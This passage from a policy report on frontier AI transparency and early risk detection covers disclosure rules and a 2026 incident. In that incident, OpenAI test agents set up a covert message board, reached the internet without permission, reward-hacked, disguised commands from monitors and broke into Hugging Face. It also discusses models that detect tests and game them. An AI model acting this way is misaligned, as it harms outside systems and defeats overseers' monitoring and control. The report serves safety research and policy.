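# Transparency obligations on frontier AI developers and the case for detecting risks early

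## What can a frontier AI developer be asked to disclose, at which stage and to whom?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. Laws in several US states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and the same laws put heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

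Transparency obligations are promises and legal duties that frontier AI developers have to tell others what they are building, how they test it, what protections they add and what has gone wrong. The main concern is catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers hold most of the evidence about that risk, but other people would bear most of the harm.

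Outsiders currently know rather little about frontier AI developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public, from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall is due to changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But most companies that appear in both editions also scored lower (Meta by 29 points, OpenAI by 14), and some stopped publishing facts they had published before. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little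 reason to earn a good one.

### What the developer knows at each stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. In practice the stages overlap, and a company may go back and forth between them many times.

Development starts with training data. Developers gather text, images and code from the internet, license more from publishers, pay people to write examples, generate more with other models, and then clean and filter the result. The company knows which sources it used, what it paid, who labelled the data and on what terms, and whether it removed dangerous material. Outsiders may get only a one-sentence summary. For its o3 model, OpenAI wrote that the training data included public internet material, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's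 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which records the evidence behind the company's index scores, gives that sentence 0 for data acquisition. Disclosure matters for security as well as copyright. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, point out that an attacker might poison the data, and that outsiders cannot judge this risk without knowing where the data came from.

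Next comes pre-training, the long computing run that gives a model its general knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Throughout, the company knows that the run is under way, how much computing power it is using and how well it is going, and it can save copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, and test them. People outside often learn that a run took place only when a product appears. Even afterwards, computing power is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave no such figures. (That model sat far below the frontier line, so commercial secrecy about the largest runs is hardly the whole explanation.)

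Post-training then makes the raw model useful through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The company therefore knows what it rewarded, which unwanted behaviours appeared and what it did about them, while a reader of the final documentation learns at most about the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. An account that covers only pre-training therefore leaves out a growing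 share of what makes a model capable.

Testing happens at every stage but is most formal before release. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. Red-teaming is testing by people who try to make the model misbehave. Companies publish a fair amount about these tests, usually in a transparency report (also called a system card or model card) released with a new model. The omissions are mostly about method. Wan and colleagues found that companies often said too little for anyone else to repeat the tests, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is. Underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous, and it can happen when testers put too little effort into elicitation,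 which means bringing out the model's full ability. A dangerous model may then get a reassuring score, and only the developer knows how hard the testers tried.

Developers then use many models internally, before releasing them or without ever doing so. Outsiders see least at this stage, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out. No customer or outside researcher has used the model, and public documents may not mention it. The developer knows what jobs the model does, which systems it can access, and what it has done wrong.

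At release the company combines the model with an interface, filters and tools, and offers it through an app, through a connection that other software can use, or as a download of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone can then probe it, but the company still knows far more than its users about who uses the model, for what, and how often the safeguards fail. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about their models' effects on the wider world, which Bommasani and colleagues call the least transparent area.

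### Four kinds of disclosure and five recipients

A company could disclose four kinds of facts along the way. The first is its activities: the training runs it is conducting or planning, the computing power they use, and where it is already using a model. The second is its decisions, such as the level of danger at which it would hold a model back, who has the authority to do so, and what they chose in a particular case. The third is the risks it has found, including test results and incidents, and the safeguards it has applied, such as refusal training, monitoring and security. The fourth is its outside suppliers of data, labour, chips, cloud computing and software.

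*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), by a group from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, is an early and fairly complete statement of the idea. It sorts information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations (safeguards). Mitigations include decisions, down to cases in which a company's own review procedures failed or it did not follow them. Suppliers appear mostly in an appendix on cybersecurity, which lists datasets, hardware, software components, cloud providers and data centre locations.

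There is a good case for separating disclosures about test results from disclosures about what a company decides to do in response. Two companies can get the same worrying result, and one can postpone its model while the other releases it, so the result alone tells a reader little about how safely either company behaves. Problems with suppliers may start before there is any model to test, in a firm that the developer neither controls nor fully understands. These kinds of disclosure overlap, though. A published frontier AI framework, which sets out how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, is mostly about decisions but also describes risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, security, incident response and the use of outside experts.

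Five groups might receive a frontier developer's disclosures. The public is the widest group and includes the journalists and academics who, Bommasani and colleagues argue, are often the first to notice harm from a technology when government has few people to look for it. Governments can ask for more sensitive detail and act on it. Auditors, independent bodies that check whether a developer does what it says and what the law requires, need enough internal access to test its claims. Other developers need warning of dangers that may affect them too, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards and often work on several companies' models. Business customers that build products on a frontier model need to know its weaknesses, especially since the people who use those products may not know they rely on it.

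Kolt and colleagues propose that developers disclose different information to different groups. Governments would see everything, including plans for training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see only the information on risks, harms and safeguards, which keeps trade secrets from competitors. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues admit that safeguards and trade secrets can overlap. A new technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

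### Promises, publication and confidential reports

A developer may disclose something because it promised to, or because a law requires it to publish the information or report it to an authority.

A voluntary promise is quick to obtain and can cover matters legislators have not settled, but nobody can enforce it, and the company largely decides what counts as keeping it. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The US federal government also relies on promises today. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government 30 days' access to a new model before they release it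 to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, California's SB 53 requires certain developers to post a frontier AI framework on their websites, along with a report on each new frontier model before they make it available to third parties. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

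Publication lets anyone compare what a company wrote with what it later did, even if no official reads the document. However, companies leave out some facts because they would help an attacker or a competitor, sometimes with good reason. A confidential report can include those facts, but its value then depends on a single reader. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body needs the security to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, the legal power and resources to respond, and independence to be a fit recipient. They note that governments would have to build much of this from scratch. They also warn that a duty to hand over test results may lead some companies to test less thoroughly, and suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report.

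### From the 2023 commitments to the first laws

The present rules grew out of voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued that September, commits companies to publishing a report on every significant new model they release, including the safety evaluations, and to sharing information on risks with one another and with governments. It covers only models more powerful than the best the company already had, and the companies meant it to last until regulation covered the same matters. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a think tank's annotated copy of the July announcement, the researcher Tim Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted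 some way for companies to prove that they had met them.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the federal government on current or planned training, on who held a model's weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming (Federal Register, 2023). Until officials set a different definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state laws later adopted. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

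In May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and share with governments or other trusted bodies what it could not make public (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The European Union followed with a binding law, the AI Act, which requires some disclosures to the public and others to authorities and business customers. In the United States, California's governor vetoed one bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

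These instruments apply at different stages. The 2023 commitments tie the public report to a model's release, and so in effect does SB 53, whose report is due before outsiders get the model. The Seoul text covers assessing risk before and during training, but only "as appropriate". Only Executive Order 14110 covered training runs that a company had planned but not begun, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Kolt and colleagues left the timing open. A rule could set a deadline, such as a fixed number of days before release, or a trigger, such as the point at which a model shows some dangerous ability. A trigger is tied more closely to the risk, but it is harder to define and works only if someone is testing the model during training.

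## Why look for risks before a model is released?

Requiring developers to report dangers during training is useful only if dangers appear that early and somebody can address them. There are five reasons to look for risks early. A model can do harm before its release. Some evidence about its behaviour appears only during training. Developers have more remedies during training than they will have later. Outsiders need time to prepare for what a new model can do. And a company may see a warning and fail to act on it.

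The possibility of harm before release, the evidence from training and the chance to fix problems early are reasons for a company to look for risks early, but they are not reasons to tell anyone else. The case for disclosure to outsiders is that they need time and that the company might not act.

### Reasons for a company to look early

Release seems the natural moment for a safety check, because that is when customers get the model. By then, though, the model has already been running on the company's computers for weeks or months. Often it runs as an agent, which means that it works through a long task by itself and uses software tools along the way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for such tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access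 and built new tests from what it had learned. (It published this on 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed a much worse failure.)

Thieves can also steal a model before its release. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, independent security researchers described more recent weaknesses, including bugs that let them read employees' internal messages. Nobody stole a model in either case, but a thief who took an unreleased model would get it without the filters and monitoring that the developer adds for customers.

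A model can also get out of a test environment and damage other people's systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so they did not exactly escape.

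Training records can also show whether a behaviour is becoming more common, which a single test of the finished model cannot. After the incident of July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had helped to produce the model mainly responsible. Agents in that run were supposed to work alone, but some sent each other messages. OpenAI found that the overall rate of this unauthorised contact had stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Agents had also probed the systems around them more often as training went on, and in some cases the training process had rewarded them for it. A test of the finished model might have shown that it probed systems, but not that training had encouraged the probing.

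A company that keeps good records of training can read them after training ends, as OpenAI did, but by then it can no longer use them to correct the run. Outsiders cannot read them without the developer's help. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests experiments that remove part of the data and measure what changes.

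Early in training, a developer can change what it rewards the model for, repair broken tasks, return to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run. Shortly before release, it can still hold the model back. After release, it can add filters or withdraw the service, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A problem found late may also affect more than one model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the incident, and had to do the same with other models derived from it.

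### Reasons to tell outsiders

Suppose a developer learns in March that an unfinished model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and plans to release it in September. The people who maintain that software could use those six months to prepare, but only if they hear about the model before its release. Early warning matters even if the developer behaves impeccably, because other companies will probably reach the same level soon afterwards, perhaps with weaker safeguards. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicts this for the abilities its own models showed in July, and expects open-source models to be among those that catch up.

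The other reason for disclosure is that the company judges the safety of its own models, and it loses money from any delay while much of the harm would fall on others. According to The New York Times, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the July incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster" on security. The public has not seen the emails, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were.

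A company can also fail to act even if no one decides to ignore a warning. The people who notice a problem may lack the authority to stop it, or may see only a small part of it. The July 2026 incident was largely this kind of failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial products. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The isolation failed, and agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use.

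OpenAI published its account on 26 August. The table gives the main dates from it, with what people noticed and who knew.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and answer, and the service becomes a message board. | OpenAI mentions no one who noticed at the time |
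| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. A team sees an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. | The team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using the message board. | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service breaks down, OpenAI opens a security incident. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the service. | Incident responders, but their leaders do not know of the message board or grasp its importance |
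| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service. | Testing staff |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. | OpenAI mentions no one who noticed at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion but does not know its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. | The public |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Staff start to shut down the tests. | OpenAI's security staff |
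| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face. | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. | The public |

Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gives a different date, probably because the two companies define the start differently, since agents were already collecting Hugging Face users' login credentials on 10 July and first got into the company's production systems on 11 July. Either way, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after they had finished (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found out first, and wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer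 asking whether the break-in had affected its own data.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

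Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the work. But they had read that the scoring system would check how they got the answers, so they searched Hugging Face for other people's test results to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their false answers on the first day and passed.

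OpenAI traces the behaviour to several causes. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Another is persistence. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents also took on each other's goals. One had reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". (Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.)

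The incident happened partly because OpenAI ran the test without the instructions and automatic checks that restrain its models in commercial use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also names weak escalation as a cause, and writes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

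Most of this is a company's account of its own mistakes. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their remit. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how good the safeguards were and how OpenAI responded. Within these limits, they had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. So there is good independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but much less about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which matters more for the argument about early detection.

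### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and alerts staff. The company found that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, it had run monitors on many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests in which the break-in occurred.

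This is evidence that the signs were visible in advance, but it probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with this incident in mind. Monitors also depend on readable reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers, noted that the agents in this attack had reasoned and exchanged messages in ordinary language, which future models may not do. The reports also disagree about how far to trust the records. OpenAI wrote that none of the agents' attempts to disguise their actions had affected the logs that its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, although only in small trials.

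A bigger problem is that an alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. OpenAI had an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Its on-call staff investigated, correctly linked the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test could continue. Eight days later a different group of responders found a more serious compromise, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the service and let the tests restart within two days. They seem to have treated it as a software fault, since few companies would restart so quickly if they thought the fault lay in the models. The team that had watched an agent misbehave in late May could have told them that the models were at fault, but it was apparently not involved.

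OpenAI now requires staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like this could have stopped the test on 27 June if staff had rated that alert as severe. But stopping that test would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible belonged to new test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would also have had to hold back new runs until it understood why agents were contacting one another.

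### What could an outside report in May have changed?

If a rule in May 2026 had required OpenAI to tell a government office whenever agents made forbidden contact with one another or with the internet, the reports would still have depended on the same people inside the company. A team whose observation never reached the leaders of incident response would probably not have sent it to a regulator on its own initiative. Whether any existing law covered the July incident is a separate question, addressed in the part on incident reporting.

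A legal duty might still have helped by changing what happened inside the company. If staff know that certain events start a reporting deadline, and that a named manager must sign the report, somebody has to tell management about those events. An internal rule can bring much the same benefit, and OpenAI is now writing one, but a company can relax its own rule when a release date is close. That is a serious worry if The New York Times is right about the executives' reply to their employees.

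Even an official with little technical knowledge who received the report could have asked whether monitors were running on these tests and who could stop the tests. The honest answers, "no" and "we are not sure", might have prompted a change. But an understaffed office might equally have filed the report and taken no action.

A warning would have had to come quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the agents that OpenAI and three other leading developers were using internally, came out on 19 May, a week after the first message. But the assessment covered February and March, so it could not have caught a problem that was just beginning. Periodic reviews are good for finding standing weaknesses, but somebody has to report an event like this one when it happens.

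A warning might have helped other companies too. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported in the autumn that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found traces of the agents' earlier activity in May. They had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and, from 13 May, sent the site oddly formatted files that looked like attempts to probe it. He and other researchers found no sign that this led to a breach, but he thinks catching it might have prevented the July breach. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, called the May activity a "clear warning sign". OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had told Hugging Face privately about Wiedermann-Moeller's findings.

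If Hugging Face had been warned in May, it could have searched its records and cancelled login credentials that its users had accidentally left in public places. The July attack began with 14 such credentials. But OpenAI's team had noticed only an agent on a message board and some forbidden internet access, so a report of what it noticed would not have mentioned Hugging Face. The report would have helped Hugging Face only if it had led OpenAI to investigate quickly where the agents had been going.

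*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned programming site, where they swapped tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. The site's moderators were deleting these pages in June. They had strong evidence of misbehaving AI agents but apparently did not know what it meant. OpenAI could have explained the pages but may not have known about them at the time. Unnamed employees later said that they had known about the wiki for weeks before Reuters made it public, and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet and did not say when it had learned of the activity. With a short public notice that OpenAI's test agents might be loose on the internet, the moderators would at least have known whom to contact.

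An outside report in May would have improved the odds of preventing the July attack, but probably not by much on its own. It would have helped mostly by making OpenAI investigate. A firm internal rule on 27 June, with the power to keep the tests shut, would have done more.

### When is thin evidence enough?

This is easier to see afterwards. In late May the evidence was thin, as it nearly always is when a problem is easiest to address. A government or company that waits for proof may get it from a disaster, but one that acts on every hint of danger will often waste money and delay useful work. Policy researchers call this the evidence dilemma.

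A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong a warning needs to be to justify a pause. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1 unit, the feared loss is 50 units, and pausing would avert half of that loss if the danger is real. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the expected benefit of pausing is *p* × 0.5 × 50, or 25*p*, which is greater than 1 when *p* exceeds 4%. At a chance of 5%, 19 out of 20 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, but the policy would still be worthwhile.

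The threshold depends on who bears the loss. If the company expects to bear only a fifth of it, 10 units instead of 50, a pause is worthwhile for the company only when the chance of the loss exceeds 20%. If a warning puts the chance between 4% and 20%, society would want a pause and the company would not, even if both agreed about the facts. This is the best general argument for telling outsiders about warnings, because it holds even if the company is careful and honest.

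The company could also investigate before deciding whether to pause. Suppose a quick investigation costs 0.1 units and shows for certain whether the danger is real, so the company pauses only when it needs to. Investigating is then better than doing nothing when 25*p* exceeds 0.1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above about 0.4%. Real investigations are less conclusive, and the harm might happen while one is under way, but almost any warning serious enough to discuss is still worth investigating.

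### False alarms

AI agents often misbehave in small ways. OpenAI finds reward hacking in all current frontier models, most of it simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website. It also notes that a good agent should sometimes take shortcuts. If each case led to a pause or a report, developers would get little done and officials would soon stop reading the reports.

By the calculation above, many false alarms are acceptable, but only when the feared loss is large and pausing would do little harm. So the response should depend on how serious the warning sign is. A copied answer might need only a log entry. An agent that reaches the internet after its developer has cut it off would need a stronger response, and OpenAI's staff had seen an agent do this by the end of May.

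A stronger version of this objection is that the Hugging Face incident has been studied so widely because its warning signs turned out to be real. Nobody has published a comparable account of the alerts that staff at OpenAI or elsewhere investigated and rightly dismissed. Without such accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether a sign like the one on 27 June leads to serious harm one time in three or one time in three hundred, so the value of *p* in the calculation is a guess. The case for looking early still stands, but this gap suggests that companies should disclose how many alerts they receive and how many turn out to matter, as well as the incidents themselves.

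### The cost of delay

Pausing costs money and delays research. OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the end of that month. Customers also wait longer for useful products. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors that take fewer precautions, which would make the pause less effective. In the earlier calculation, if a pause averted only a twentieth of the loss because others carried on, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of real danger exceeded 40%.

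That is a good argument against a long pause by a single company in response to a danger the whole industry shares, but a much weaker one against stopping one test. The danger in June came from OpenAI's own agents on OpenAI's own computers, so stopping them would have worked whatever other companies did. Delaying ExploitGym's measurement of a research model's ability by a week or two would have done little harm, since the model had no release date. Because OpenAI acted late, it had to shut down whole families of models and rebuild much of its research infrastructure after the breach.

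However, if a warning from monitoring always leads to an expensive pause, a company may prefer not to monitor. Kolt and colleagues raised the same worry about tests that a developer would have to report. OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on these tests looks more like an oversight than an attempt to avoid finding problems, but a rule that only penalises companies for what they find would encourage both. It makes sense to also require a minimum level of monitoring, so that companies gain nothing by not looking.

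### Rules fixed too soon

A rule written in 2025 would probably have listed the dangers people worried about then, such as help with biological weapons. Few legislators would have thought of agents that leave each other notes. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and concedes in its report that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. On this view, rules based on one unusual incident would do little to prepare anyone for risks other than a repeat of it.

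The objection holds for lists of forbidden behaviours but is weaker against rules about procedure. A developer doesn't need to know what the danger will look like to keep training records, monitor its internal tests, name the person who may stop a run, and pause when nobody can explain what an agent is doing. Each of these measures would have helped in July, and none depends on the details of this case. The case was also less isolated than OpenAI's phrase implies. The New York Times counted about a dozen incidents in which the company's systems hacked organisations, tried to, or misbehaved in other ways without instruction.

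A weakness of procedural rules is that someone still has to decide when they apply. A duty to pause after a "severe" alert means little until the company says which alerts are severe. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published its report in August.

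## Which early warning signs can be measured, and how far can they be trusted?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers forecast a new model's abilities before a large training run, using weaker models from earlier runs and small experiments. They would then test the new model at regular intervals while it trains. The tests would measure both dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone build a weapon, and harmful tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. A bad enough result would be a reason to pause the run, find out why the problem arose, and change the training or settle for a smaller model.

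Besides test results, a developer can learn about risks from software that reads the model's reasoning during training, from counts of how often the model cheats, and from its own staff. None of these is reliable enough to use alone.

### Testing an unfinished model

To test a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), a developer gives it a fixed set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and compares its score with those of earlier checkpoints and with a danger level chosen in advance. Thorough testing is slow, so it makes sense to run quick automatic tests often and a full assessment only when something triggers it.

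Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, had two such triggers. One was an improvement on automatic tests equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. The other was six months passing, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can make a model more capable without another large training run. A named officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

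Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. Checking every six months may be often enough for abilities that grow with the size of a model, but it is too slow for misbehaviour, since OpenAI's agents went from their first message to the break-in at Hugging Face in two months.

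Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models choose and justify their own trigger points. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can base these on elapsed time, computing power, development milestones, who can use the model, or what it has access to. What a model has access to matters because connecting it to the internet, for example, can make it more dangerous without further training.

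A checkpoint can easily look weaker than it is. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) describes tests on an open model whose developer published checkpoints from every stage of training. At the start of pre-training, none of the model's answers followed the format the test required, and by the end 68% did. A low score on an early checkpoint may therefore show only that the model cannot yet follow instructions. Developers can briefly post-train a checkpoint before testing it, but that takes computing power and skilled people away from the main run. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do. By the same logic, a low score on a checkpoint is weak evidence of safety, even though a high score is good evidence of danger.

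### Skills that come before a dangerous one

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) suggested that developers look for "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires. In its example, a thief cannot rob a vault without understanding locks and cannot pick a lock without handling tools. Developers would agree on a list of such skills for each dangerous ability, group them into zones by how close they are to that ability, and tell a government AI safety institute as soon as a test finds one.

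Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic considered a model unable to automate AI research if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A negative result like this is easy to obtain and fairly convincing. A positive one is hard to interpret, since the model may be close to the dangerous ability or far from it. Such tests also become obsolete as models improve. Once models can do a day's programming, this one can no longer rule anything out, and the developer needs a harder one. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger level.

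The method also depends on the listed skill being necessary. A model might reach the same result by a route nobody thought of, or a person might supply the missing skill, as Shevlane and colleagues pointed out.

Pistillo and Stix apply their scale to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. At the low end, a model can reason about itself and the existence of oversight. Further up, it can lie about its abilities in tests. At the top, it can game tests without anyone noticing, so the tests are least informative about the models most capable of scheming.

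### Models that recognise a test

Current models are already partway up that scale. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) measured how often checkpoints from o3's training wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. OpenAI had not trained the model on such tests, and more recent training runs have shown a similar increase.

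A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing group Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test. The OLMo study cites a finding by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute that open models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when they had written that they might be in a test.

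Tests are also easy to recognise. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

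The remedy Williams and colleagues propose is to build tests out of real use. When they replayed real GPT-5.2 conversations and had the same model write new replies, signs of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in ordinary traffic. Agents are harder, because a replayed agent needs files and websites that respond convincingly. The researchers had another model play the part of these tools. At first a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs, but with more information about the original session the figure rose to 49.5%, and 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. (This was for coding work by OpenAI's staff, so it may not carry over to other kinds of agent.)

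### Does an early copy predict the finished model?

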